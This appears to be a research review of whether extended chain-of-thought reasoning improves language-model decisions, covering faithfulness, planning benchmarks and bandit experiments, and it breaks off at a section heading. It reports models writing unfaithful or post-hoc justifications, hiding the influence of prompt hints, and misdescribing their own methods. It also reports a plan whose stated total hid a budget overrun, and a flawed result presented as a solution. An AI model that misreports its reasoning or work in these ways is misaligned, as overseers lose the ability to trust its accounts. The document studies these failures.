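# Does extended chain-of-thought reasoning improve decisions, or only make errors more persuasive? Evidence from reasoning-specialised language models

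## What reasoning models do, and what it means for a decision to improve

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem at length in writing before it gives an answer. Well-known early examples are o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought, and the full text from a single run a reasoning trace. A standard model answers directly or after a few lines of working. People now ask reasoning models to draw up plans, weigh gambles and advise on whether to take money now or wait for more, so it matters whether the working improves the models' choices or only makes them sound better.

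### How written steps can help

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each pass through its network, it reads all the text so far and produces one new token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, point out that this loop is the same in ordinary and reasoning models. The difference is that a reasoning model has learned to produce a long run of intermediate tokens before the answer.

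*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why writing out intermediate steps might help. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that gave only the answer wrote 27. When the prompt led it to show its working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9. The 3 was already in the text when the model reached the addition, so the model could use it as input, just as it used the question.

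A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations in one pass can each depend on the one before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that generating T intermediate tokens raises the possible number of dependent operations to T. They also trained small networks on four tasks. Three of the tasks, such as composing a series of permutations, seem to need steps in strict order. Without a chain of thought, the networks failed on these or needed many layers, but with one, a modest number of layers was enough. The fourth task, modular addition, splits into parts that a network can compute in parallel, and a single layer could handle its simplest form.

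The number of steps matters too. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) treat each token as a kind of memory the network can carry forward. They found that the network gains little if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the network can imitate any finite-state machine, a simple device that updates its state with each symbol it reads. Under standard conjectures, a network that answers at once cannot imitate all such machines.

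These proofs show what a network could compute with the right weights, but a trained model may not use its tokens that way. Wei and colleagues ran two controls on trained models. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of words before answering. In the other, it gave its reasoning after the answer. Neither did better than answering directly. The dots result fits the theory, because a row of dots gives the network more computation but carries no partial result from one step to the next. On problems that needed only one step, real chains of thought helped very little or did harm. The largest gains should therefore come in decisions like a ten-move plan, where each move depends on the last, and smaller gains in decisions that only require comparing two options once.

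### From prompting to a thinking switch

Wei and colleagues, at Google, put eight worked examples into the prompt, and the model imitated them without any retraining. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But even in these first experiments, smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and scored lower than when they answered directly.

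OpenAI then trained o1 to reason step by step using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's standard model. Accuracy also rose with test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI published neither the training recipe nor the raw chains of thought.

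DeepSeek published much more. The cleanest case is R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, which DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the working and the answer in the right places. Training then compared each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

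Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Over the course of training, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer, with more checking and more fresh starts.

This reward did not depend on whether the working was true or whether it described how the network reached the answer. It favoured whatever text tended to come before correct answers, which is a reason to expect the text to be useful but not to expect it to be an honest record. R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer the term "derivational traces" to "reasoning traces", because the usual term implies that the text is reasoning, which researchers have yet to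 show.

The next step was to combine both behaviours in one model. Dave Bergmann of IBM, in *What is a reasoning model?*, credits his own company's Granite 3.2 with the first thinking switch, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed that month. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that the switch lets the same model think longer before it answers, rather than calling up a different model. Developers could also set a budget of thinking tokens, and OpenAI offered low, medium and high reasoning effort for o1 and o3. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, defines a thinking mode as either a choice between on and off or a maximum number of reasoning tokens.

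### Three questions in one

Whether extended reasoning improves decisions or only makes errors more persuasive is really three separate questions. The first is whether the model chooses better when it reasons at length. The second is whether the text it writes determines what it chooses. The third is whether readers accept wrong answers because the reasons given for them look good.

The answers can differ. Suppose a pension fund uses a model to advise 100 members, each of whom can take a lump sum now or a larger payment later, and every case has a right answer. With thinking off, the model is right 70 times. Clerks check its one-line recommendations and catch 18 of the 30 errors, so 12 members get bad advice. With thinking on, the model is right 85 times, but each of its 15 errors now comes with a page of orderly arithmetic. The clerks catch only 3, so 12 members still get bad advice. An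 engineer then swaps the order in which the prompt lists the two options. In 10 of the 15 bad cases the recommendation flips, and the arithmetic supporting it looks just as orderly. The model chooses better with thinking on, but its written reasoning played little part in most of its remaining errors, and the clerks have become worse at finding them.

The case is invented, but parts of it resemble real results. When Kambhampati and colleagues gave reasoning models planning problems with no solution, the models confidently produced impossible plans and gave elaborate, false justifications for them.

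### What "better" can mean

For a plan, better can mean valid, which requires that every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal. A program can check this. For a gamble, better usually means a higher expected reward, which is the average payoff weighted by the chance of each outcome. A 60% chance of £100 is worth £60 on average, so it beats a certain £50. Another standard is consistency across equivalent questions. A model that recommends an operation with a 90% survival rate should not reject it when the prompt gives a 10% death rate instead. Sometimes the standard is a goal that the user has stated. If the user needs to pay rent on Friday, a smaller sum today may be a better choice than a larger sum later, however much larger it is.

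These standards can conflict. A model that always took the earliest payment would be consistent but would often end up with less money. One that always maximised expected money would fail a user who had said she could not afford to lose her stake.

Developers mostly train and test reasoning models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Bergmann notes that researchers have done much less work on reasoning in subjective domains. OpenAI had human trainers compare answers from an early version of o1 with those of GPT-4o. The trainers preferred o1 by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural language tasks. High scores in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about how well a model makes decisions that have no known correct answer.

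### Which comparisons can show an effect

The best test of whether reasoning changes choices is to run the same model with thinking on and off, so that different weights can't explain the result. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, did this with three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. The models responded to how methodical a source sounded and ignored whether its statistics were possible. Turning thinking on changed how strongly presentation swayed them, by amounts that varied with the model, but no model got better at telling impossible numbers from valid ones.

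Even in this design, turning reasoning off may not remove all of it. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compared the "off" mode of released models with a model that had learned only to answer directly. The "off" answers were longer and still contained some reflective phrases. A study that finds a small difference between on and off may therefore have compared a lot of reasoning with a little.

Comparing one model at several effort levels is nearly as good. The weights again stay fixed, and the results form a curve that can reveal a peak two settings would miss. However, these settings control reasoning length only loosely. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally stopped short of its budget, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 did not reliably keep to length limits in the prompt. A fair comparison therefore counts every answer under the setting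 that produced it.

Comparing a reasoning model with a standard one is much weaker evidence. The gap between o1 and GPT-4o on the AIME is very large, but the two models were trained differently, and some of o1's training may have improved its mathematics regardless of how much it writes. Such a comparison can help a buyer choose a model, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the written reasoning.

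Sorting one model's answers by their natural length is the weakest way to test whether longer reasoning helps. Hard problems lead to both longer traces and more errors, so long answers will often be wrong even if the extra text does no harm.

Turning on reasoning adds both the text and the computation used to write it. Either could be responsible for a better choice, so none of these designs settles whether the text itself causes the improvement.

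### Faithfulness and post-hoc rationalisation

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. It differs from plausibility, which is a matter of how convincing the text is to a reader; *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with making that distinction formal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four requirements:

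- causal relevance: changing a step, for instance to its opposite, should be able to change the answer
- causal dependence: the answer should come from the reasoning and not from something else
- completeness: the text should mention every factor that mattered
- soundness: the steps should follow proper standards of inference, though the authors relax this one, since a model may really have reasoned badly

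Their example is a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. If someone adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The working looks the same as before, even though the answer came from the hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by the path information takes. In faithful reasoning, information goes from the prompt to the chain of thought and from there to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, information also goes directly from the prompt to the answer. A reader can't tell from the text which kind of reasoning a model used. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) likewise notes that a chain can match the correct solution at every step and still have no influence on the answer. To test for that influence,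 an experimenter has to change a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

Post-hoc rationalisation means writing reasons to justify a choice that was fixed on other grounds. The term "post-hoc" is slightly misleading here, because a reasoning model writes its reasons before its answer, though after the choice is settled. A rationalised choice isn't necessarily bad. A model may settle on the right option at once and then write a sound argument that had no effect on the choice.

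The idea goes back to research on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied it when the interviewer suggested it. They concluded that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause rather than by looking inward. In their view, such explanations can be correct, but only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

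Something similar happens in language models. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup, matching "something near 36" with "something near 60". When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Psychologists have disputed how far the stockings study reaches. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that it tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe the decision itself. That objection may defend human introspection, but it does little to defend chains of thought, because this report defines faithfulness in terms of causes. Ericsson and Simon's reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) is more useful. They distinguished thinking aloud during a task from explaining oneself afterwards, and argued that the inaccurate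 reports arose because people were asked about things they had never attended to and so had to guess.

A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than like the shoppers' explanations, because the model writes it before answering and reads it while working. That is some reason to trust it more than Haiku's account of its own addition. But Ericsson and Simon defended only reports of information the speaker was attending to. The order of two options, or a hint in the prompt, can sway a model without appearing in its trace, and R1-Zero's training reward did not penalise such omissions.

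## Planning benchmarks: reasoning models against standard models

Planning is a good first test of whether models make better decisions when they reason at length, because writing out the steps should help most there.

### What a planning problem is

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The state is a list of the facts that are true at the moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one where the goal holds. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, use this standard definition. Each action changes the state by a simple rule:

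new state = old state − removed facts + added facts

In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and it can put the block on the table or on another clear block. Suppose C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A checker goes through a six-action plan like this:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
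|---|---|---|
| Lift C off A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| Put C on the table | The hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| Put B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B on C; A on the table |
| Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
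| Put A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A on B, B on C |

Each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken, and the final state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid. The checker doesn't compare the plan with a reference answer, so any other valid plan would also pass.

A plan that began by picking up A would fail at once, because C is on top of it. A more tempting mistake is to move C to the table and then put A onto B. All four actions are legal and achieve half the goal, but B can't go onto C until A comes off again. If the plan stops there, the checker rejects it because the full goal isn't met. Avoiding this mistake requires looking a few moves ahead.

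Researchers usually write planning problems in a formal language called PDDL and check the plans with a program called VAL. Classical planners are programs that search for a plan directly from the PDDL description, without a language model.

### Standard models and the jump with o1

Standard models did badly. In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4, then the strongest model they could test, 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 (34%). Across all the domains in the study, only about 12% of its plans worked. People who tried the Blocksworld problems did much better.

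The team then renamed the actions and objects in the problems without changing the logic. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 when the new names were misleading words and 12 when they were random strings. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner because it never uses the meaning of a name.

One of their prompts showed GPT-4 how to check a plan in writing by giving the state before each action, explaining why the action is legal, and giving the state after it. This raised the score only from 206 to 214 on plain Blocksworld and from 26 to 54 on the version with misleading names, so prompting a standard model to write out its steps was clearly not enough to make it plan well.

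Training a model to reason made far more difference. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested o1-preview, the first public version of o1, on PlanBench, the group's planning benchmark. It solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems. The group's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*, lists later results alongside it:

| Model | Type | Plain names | Misleading names | Random names | Longer problems |
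|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | standard | 54.8% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | standard | 62.6% | 0.8% | – | – |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 10% |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 99.1% | 43.3% | 25.8% | 53.6% |

The most informative results come from the disguised problems, where the standard models' scores dropped to almost nothing and the reasoning models' scores dropped less. This suggests that the reasoning models worked partly from the logic of the problems, which renaming doesn't change, and partly from having seen Blocksworld before. o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored lower than LLaMA-3.1 405B on the plain problems but much higher when the names were misleading. Still, Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in the tests that o1-preview took.

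These comparisons are between different models, so training may account for part of the gap. The same team's journal article, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (2025), reports that reasoning models were slow and that their costs were high and hard to predict. In a case study, other ways of using test-time compute did just as well for the same price. Some of o1's advantage may therefore come from how much computation it used, not specifically from using it on a long chain of thought.

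### One model with thinking off and on

A cleaner test is to compare a single model with thinking turned on and off. Masud, Alam and Islam (2026) did this in *BANGLAPLAN* with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems in Bangla about everyday matters in Bangladesh, such as clinic appointments, ferry journeys, factory shifts and relief supplies.

In one problem, a student must print her admit card before an exam. The print shop opens at 8:00, printing takes 10 minutes and the journey takes 25, so the earliest she can arrive is 8:35. A plan exists if the exam gate closes at 8:45, but if it closes at 8:30, the right answer is "infeasible". The benchmark has 744 problems with a solution and 256 without one. Changing a single number in this way produced many of the unsolvable problems.

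Each prompt states what to optimise and how to break ties, so that every solvable problem has exactly one correct answer. The main score, exact match, is the share of all answers that match the correct one in the required format. It combines two abilities:

exact match = 0.744 × share of solvable problems with the correct plan + 0.256 × share of unsolvable problems called infeasible

A program that always answered "infeasible" would score 25.6%, so the total means little without its parts.

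| Qwen3.5-27B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| **All problems:** exact match | 30.9% | 80.3% |
| **Solvable:** correct plan | 19.5% | 76.9% |
| **Solvable:** wrong plan | 39.5% | 14.5% |
| **Solvable:** wrongly called infeasible | 41.0% | 2.0% |
| **Solvable:** format error | 0% | 6.6% |
| **Unsolvable:** correctly called infeasible | 64.1% | 90.2% |
| **Unsolvable:** plan offered anyway | 35.9% | 6.2% |
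| **Unsolvable:** format error | 0% | 3.5% |

With thinking off, more than half the model's score came from answering "infeasible", which it did on 46.9% of all problems. With thinking on, it gave that answer much less often on solvable problems and more often on unsolvable ones. A general shift toward or away from "infeasible" would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the model had become better at telling the two kinds of problem apart. Turning thinking on raised the score by 49.4 points, compared with 27.6 points for moving from the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to the 27-billion one with thinking off.

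The size of the gain from thinking depended on the kind of answer. When the model had to choose a set of items, for example within a budget, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 84.5%. It rose from 28.6% to 68.6% for schedules and from 64.0% to 99.0% for picking a single label. Thinking helped on both easy and hard problems. The share of correct plans rose from 37.2% to 91.6% in the easiest group and from 7.4% to 59.6% in the hardest, which involved more than 20 constraints and supporting facts.

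Even with thinking on, the model got about four in ten of the hard solvable problems wrong. It also broke the required format on 5.8% of all problems, which it never did with thinking off. Masud and colleagues examined wrong plans from two other models by hand. Of 50 wrong plans from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen, which answered directly, 49 broke a firm constraint. One plan seated 3,300 exam candidates when there were only 3,000, and others copied the date from the example showing the answer format.

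The best model on the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoned at low effort and missed only 13 of the 1,000 problems. Its errors were much harder to spot. Three of its six wrong plans for solvable problems failed only on a tie-break, and another started an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test when the prompt required 45. For one unsolvable problem, it gave a plan that exceeded the budget of 61,799 taka by one taka, but it reported the total as 60,300, so anyone who checked only that figure would have approved the plan.

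The prompts asked for a structured answer without telling the model to reason, so with thinking off it answered directly. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with almost none, and a few lines of working might have closed part of the gap. It also covers only one model and one prompt for each problem. Even so, an effect this large with the weights unchanged is strong evidence that extended reasoning can improve plans.

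### Apple's puzzles

A well-known study from Apple points to limits. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder simply by making them bigger:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255.
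- Checker Jumping: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding or jumping. With n of each colour this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks, much as in Blocksworld.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a standard model from the same company. They ran 25 attempts at each problem size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

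The results depended on puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did at least as well as the thinking models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, though the thinking models reached that point at larger sizes.

The first range seems to conflict with BANGLAPLAN, where thinking helped even on easy problems. One likely reason is that a model without thinking can use the moves it has already written in a Hanoi solution to work out the next one, whereas a finished schedule in a fixed format gives it much less to build on.

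Apple also compared the models at equal token budgets, counting a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. This is fairer to standard models, which can make many short attempts with the tokens a reasoning model uses for one long one. The same three ranges of difficulty appeared, so the reasoning models' advantage on medium puzzles doesn't come only from using more tokens. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, standard models did about as well as reasoning models under the same rule. This way of scoring reflects practical use only if someone can tell which attempt is right.

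Three further results made the study famous. The models wrote longer traces as puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse their traces got shorter, well before they ran out of tokens. Giving the models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help, even though they then only had to carry it out. Solution length also didn't predict failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, typically by about the fourth move.

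Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity. Several replies blamed the tests instead.

### Which objections hold

The clearest fault was in River Crossing. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that with a three-person boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple had counted every attempt at these unsolvable puzzles as a failure. The objection is correct, and Apple later dropped the larger sizes. Apple also noted that the models it tested had mostly failed starting at three pairs, a size that can be solved.

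In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat but struggled with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. A puzzle with many pairs can be long but easy if the boat has enough room, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

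The objection about output limits is only partly right. By Lawsen's estimate, each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit rules out a full solution with more than 12 disks. Apple removed those sizes too. But the collapse began at around 8 disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped early to avoid long answers, quoting one that did so. That may explain some failures, but Apple's simulator usually found a wrong move early. With 10 disks, the wrong move came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

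Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from where the last one ended. Even with these shorter outputs, the model still had difficulty at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

Another objection is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability pᵐ. At 99% accuracy per move, it would finish a 31-move puzzle 73% of the time but a 255-move puzzle only 8% of the time. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that Apple should have compared its results with a curve like this. They are right that a steep fall in completed puzzles doesn't prove a sudden loss of reasoning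 ability. But accumulated errors can't explain the failures on River Crossing, because even 90% accuracy per move would complete an 11-move puzzle 31% of the time.

Apple replied that R1 still collapsed when it chose tokens without randomness. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness. R1 did slightly better with randomness, solving 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles.

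The last objection is that Apple did not let the models write and run programs. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always produced a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Khan and colleagues tested o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat. Without tools it failed, and it sometimes declared this solvable puzzle "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved the puzzle for 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first method failed when it ran the program, so it switched to another. GPT-4o, a standard model with the same tool, ran a flawed method and presented the result as a solution.

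The objection that models should be allowed to write code is decisive for anyone who needs a working plan, but it doesn't refute Apple's narrower finding about plans that a model works out in text alone. Apple replied that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. That may be true of Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't explain how o4-mini recognised that its first method had failed.

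The experiments still show that the models of early 2025, working in text alone, could not reliably carry out long procedures or plans with tight constraints. They don't establish a fixed limit for reasoning models, and later models have done much better.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test than PlanBench and later updated it with 2026 models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt and no tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

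| System | Type | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | standard model | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning model | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | reasoning model | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | reasoning model | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | classical planner | 234 | 234 |

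DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both on the normal problems and solved only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu on the disguised ones. R1 solved 41% fewer problems when the names were changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. This sensitivity to names, which stood out in o1, has therefore almost disappeared in the best model tested.

Memory may still have helped. Gemini's traces show that it recognised four of the eight domains despite their random names, for instance identifying Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from its structure alone. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only 7 fewer problems than before, out of 141, so recalling familiar puzzles can't account for most of its success.

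The overall score combines very different results across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts, while the best planner solved 38. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's success at the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a large boat. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator, so length alone is no longer the barrier it seemed to be in Apple's study.

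Classical planners still have some clear advantages. They often find a plan within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Classical planners return only valid plans, whereas a language model's plan needs checking. They are also still much better at finding the shortest plan, which this test did not require.

The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is probably due to training for reasoning, as Corrêa and colleagues suggest, but the two models also differ in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces on the disguised problems, as one would expect if it used them to work out information that the names no longer provided. But a valid plan doesn't prove that the model used its trace this way, and experiments that edit the traces suggest that written lookahead may not determine a model's moves.

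### ARC-AGI-3

In the tests above, the prompt gives the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games in which a player has to discover both by trying things out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

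Progress this fast makes it unwise to treat any failure in this section as permanent. But the rise is weak evidence of how much reasoning contributed, because the March and November scores belong to different models with different training. The games also test whether a model can interpret what is on the screen, explore efficiently and keep track of what it has already tried. The setup around the model also matters a great deal. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one.

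## Experiments on choice under uncertainty

Most of the planning problems above stated every relevant fact. In many real decisions, some facts are missing, so a model must also choose what to find out. So far, longer reasoning has helped more with drawing conclusions than with gathering evidence.

### Exploring and exploiting

Researchers often study choice under uncertainty with multi-armed bandits, which are named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several machines, or arms, without knowing what each one pays on average.

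Suppose someone has ten turns on two machines. Machine A pays £5 on average and machine B pays £7, but single payouts vary a lot. She plays A twice and wins £6 and £5, then plays B once and wins £3. Exploiting means going back to A, which looks better so far. Exploring means trying B again, because one payout is weak evidence. Regret measures what her choices cost compared with playing the best machine every time:

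regret = sum over all turns of (best machine's average − chosen machine's average)

Her two turns on A have cost £2 each. If she plays A for the remaining seven turns, her regret will reach £18, but if she switches to B it will stay at £4. She doesn't know that B pays more, though, and if it paid only £3 on average, each turn on it would cost her £2. Exploring risks a loss now for a possible gain later, so it has something in common with intertemporal choice.

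A standard rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", handles the trade-off by adding a bonus to each arm's average so far. The bonus shrinks as the player tries the arm more often. In a simple version, an arm with n tries gets:

value = average so far + √(1/n)

UCB gives an untried arm an infinite bonus, so it tries every arm once before comparing them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five coloured buttons. After three presses, green had given a reward of 1.41, red 0.45 and blue −1.91, while yellow and orange were still untried. A greedy player would press green again, but UCB tries yellow. After ten presses, green's average had fallen to 0.54 and red's had risen to 1.13, so green's first reward had been lucky.

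### Knowing what to do and doing it

Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2, a family of standard Google models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on bandits like this. With ten buttons and 50 turns, models that answered directly tried only about a quarter of the buttons. When the models wrote out brief reasoning first, the smallest tried 40% of the buttons and the two larger ones tried 65%. Even then, they mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten turns.

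To find out whether the models didn't know a better method, the team asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the value of every button and then act on the result. They compared its values with the true ones at each turn. They counted the working as correct if it ranked the right button highest, even if the arithmetic was slightly off.

By this standard, 87% of the model's rationales were correct, but the model often didn't act on them. When its rationale was correct, it took the greedy option 64% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 58% according to the results section, which also says it chose the button that the rule recommended only 21% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap, and it is a clear case of written reasoning that didn't determine the choice.

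The gap is more specific than its name suggests. The team labelled a choice greedy if it was the best of the buttons already tried but not the best overall. Under UCB, a greedy choice is possible only while some button is still untried, so the model typically erred by working out that it should try a new button and then pressing a familiar one. A single neglected button could produce dozens of these errors, because it stayed at the top of the correct ranking on every later turn. The 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB's performance when the team made it try every button at the start.

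Reinforcement learning also reduced regret in the two smaller models, which the team trained on their own written reasoning with the payouts as the reward. The smallest model then tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share further, from 50% to 70%. The percentages for the knowing-doing gap come from the largest model, however, so they don't show how much of the gap this training closed.

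Written reasoning mattered a lot when the model learned by trial and error. Without it, the trained 2-billion-parameter model barely matched what the untrained one had achieved by reasoning in writing. When the team instead trained the model to copy UCB's choices, the model did about as well as UCB, whether or not the examples included the calculations.

### More thinking in the same model

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two models that, unlike Gemma 2, are reasoning models. They varied the amount of thinking by running OpenAI's o3-mini at low and high effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a thinking budget. They then compared the results with data from people who had played the same bandit tasks.

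To describe how each player explored, they fitted a formula to its choices:

chance of choosing an arm ∝ exp(β × (estimated average + φ × uncertainty + ρ if chosen last time))

A low β means the player chooses partly at random. A high φ means it deliberately picks arms it knows little about, which is called directed exploration. A high ρ means it tends to repeat its earlier choices.

In a two-armed bandit task with fixed average rewards, more thinking generally made choices less random and exploration more directed. Gemini moved towards the human level of directed exploration, and o3-mini exceeded it.

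A harder version had four arms, whose averages started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and drifted for 300 turns. The drift pulled every average towards 50, on average halving its distance from 50 in about 42 turns. A player who settled on the best arm therefore had to keep checking the others. More thinking again raised φ, but φ remained far below the human level. People had the lowest regret, beating both the standard algorithms and the language models. Each model played only 15 of these longer games per setting, so small differences between models mean little.

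### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

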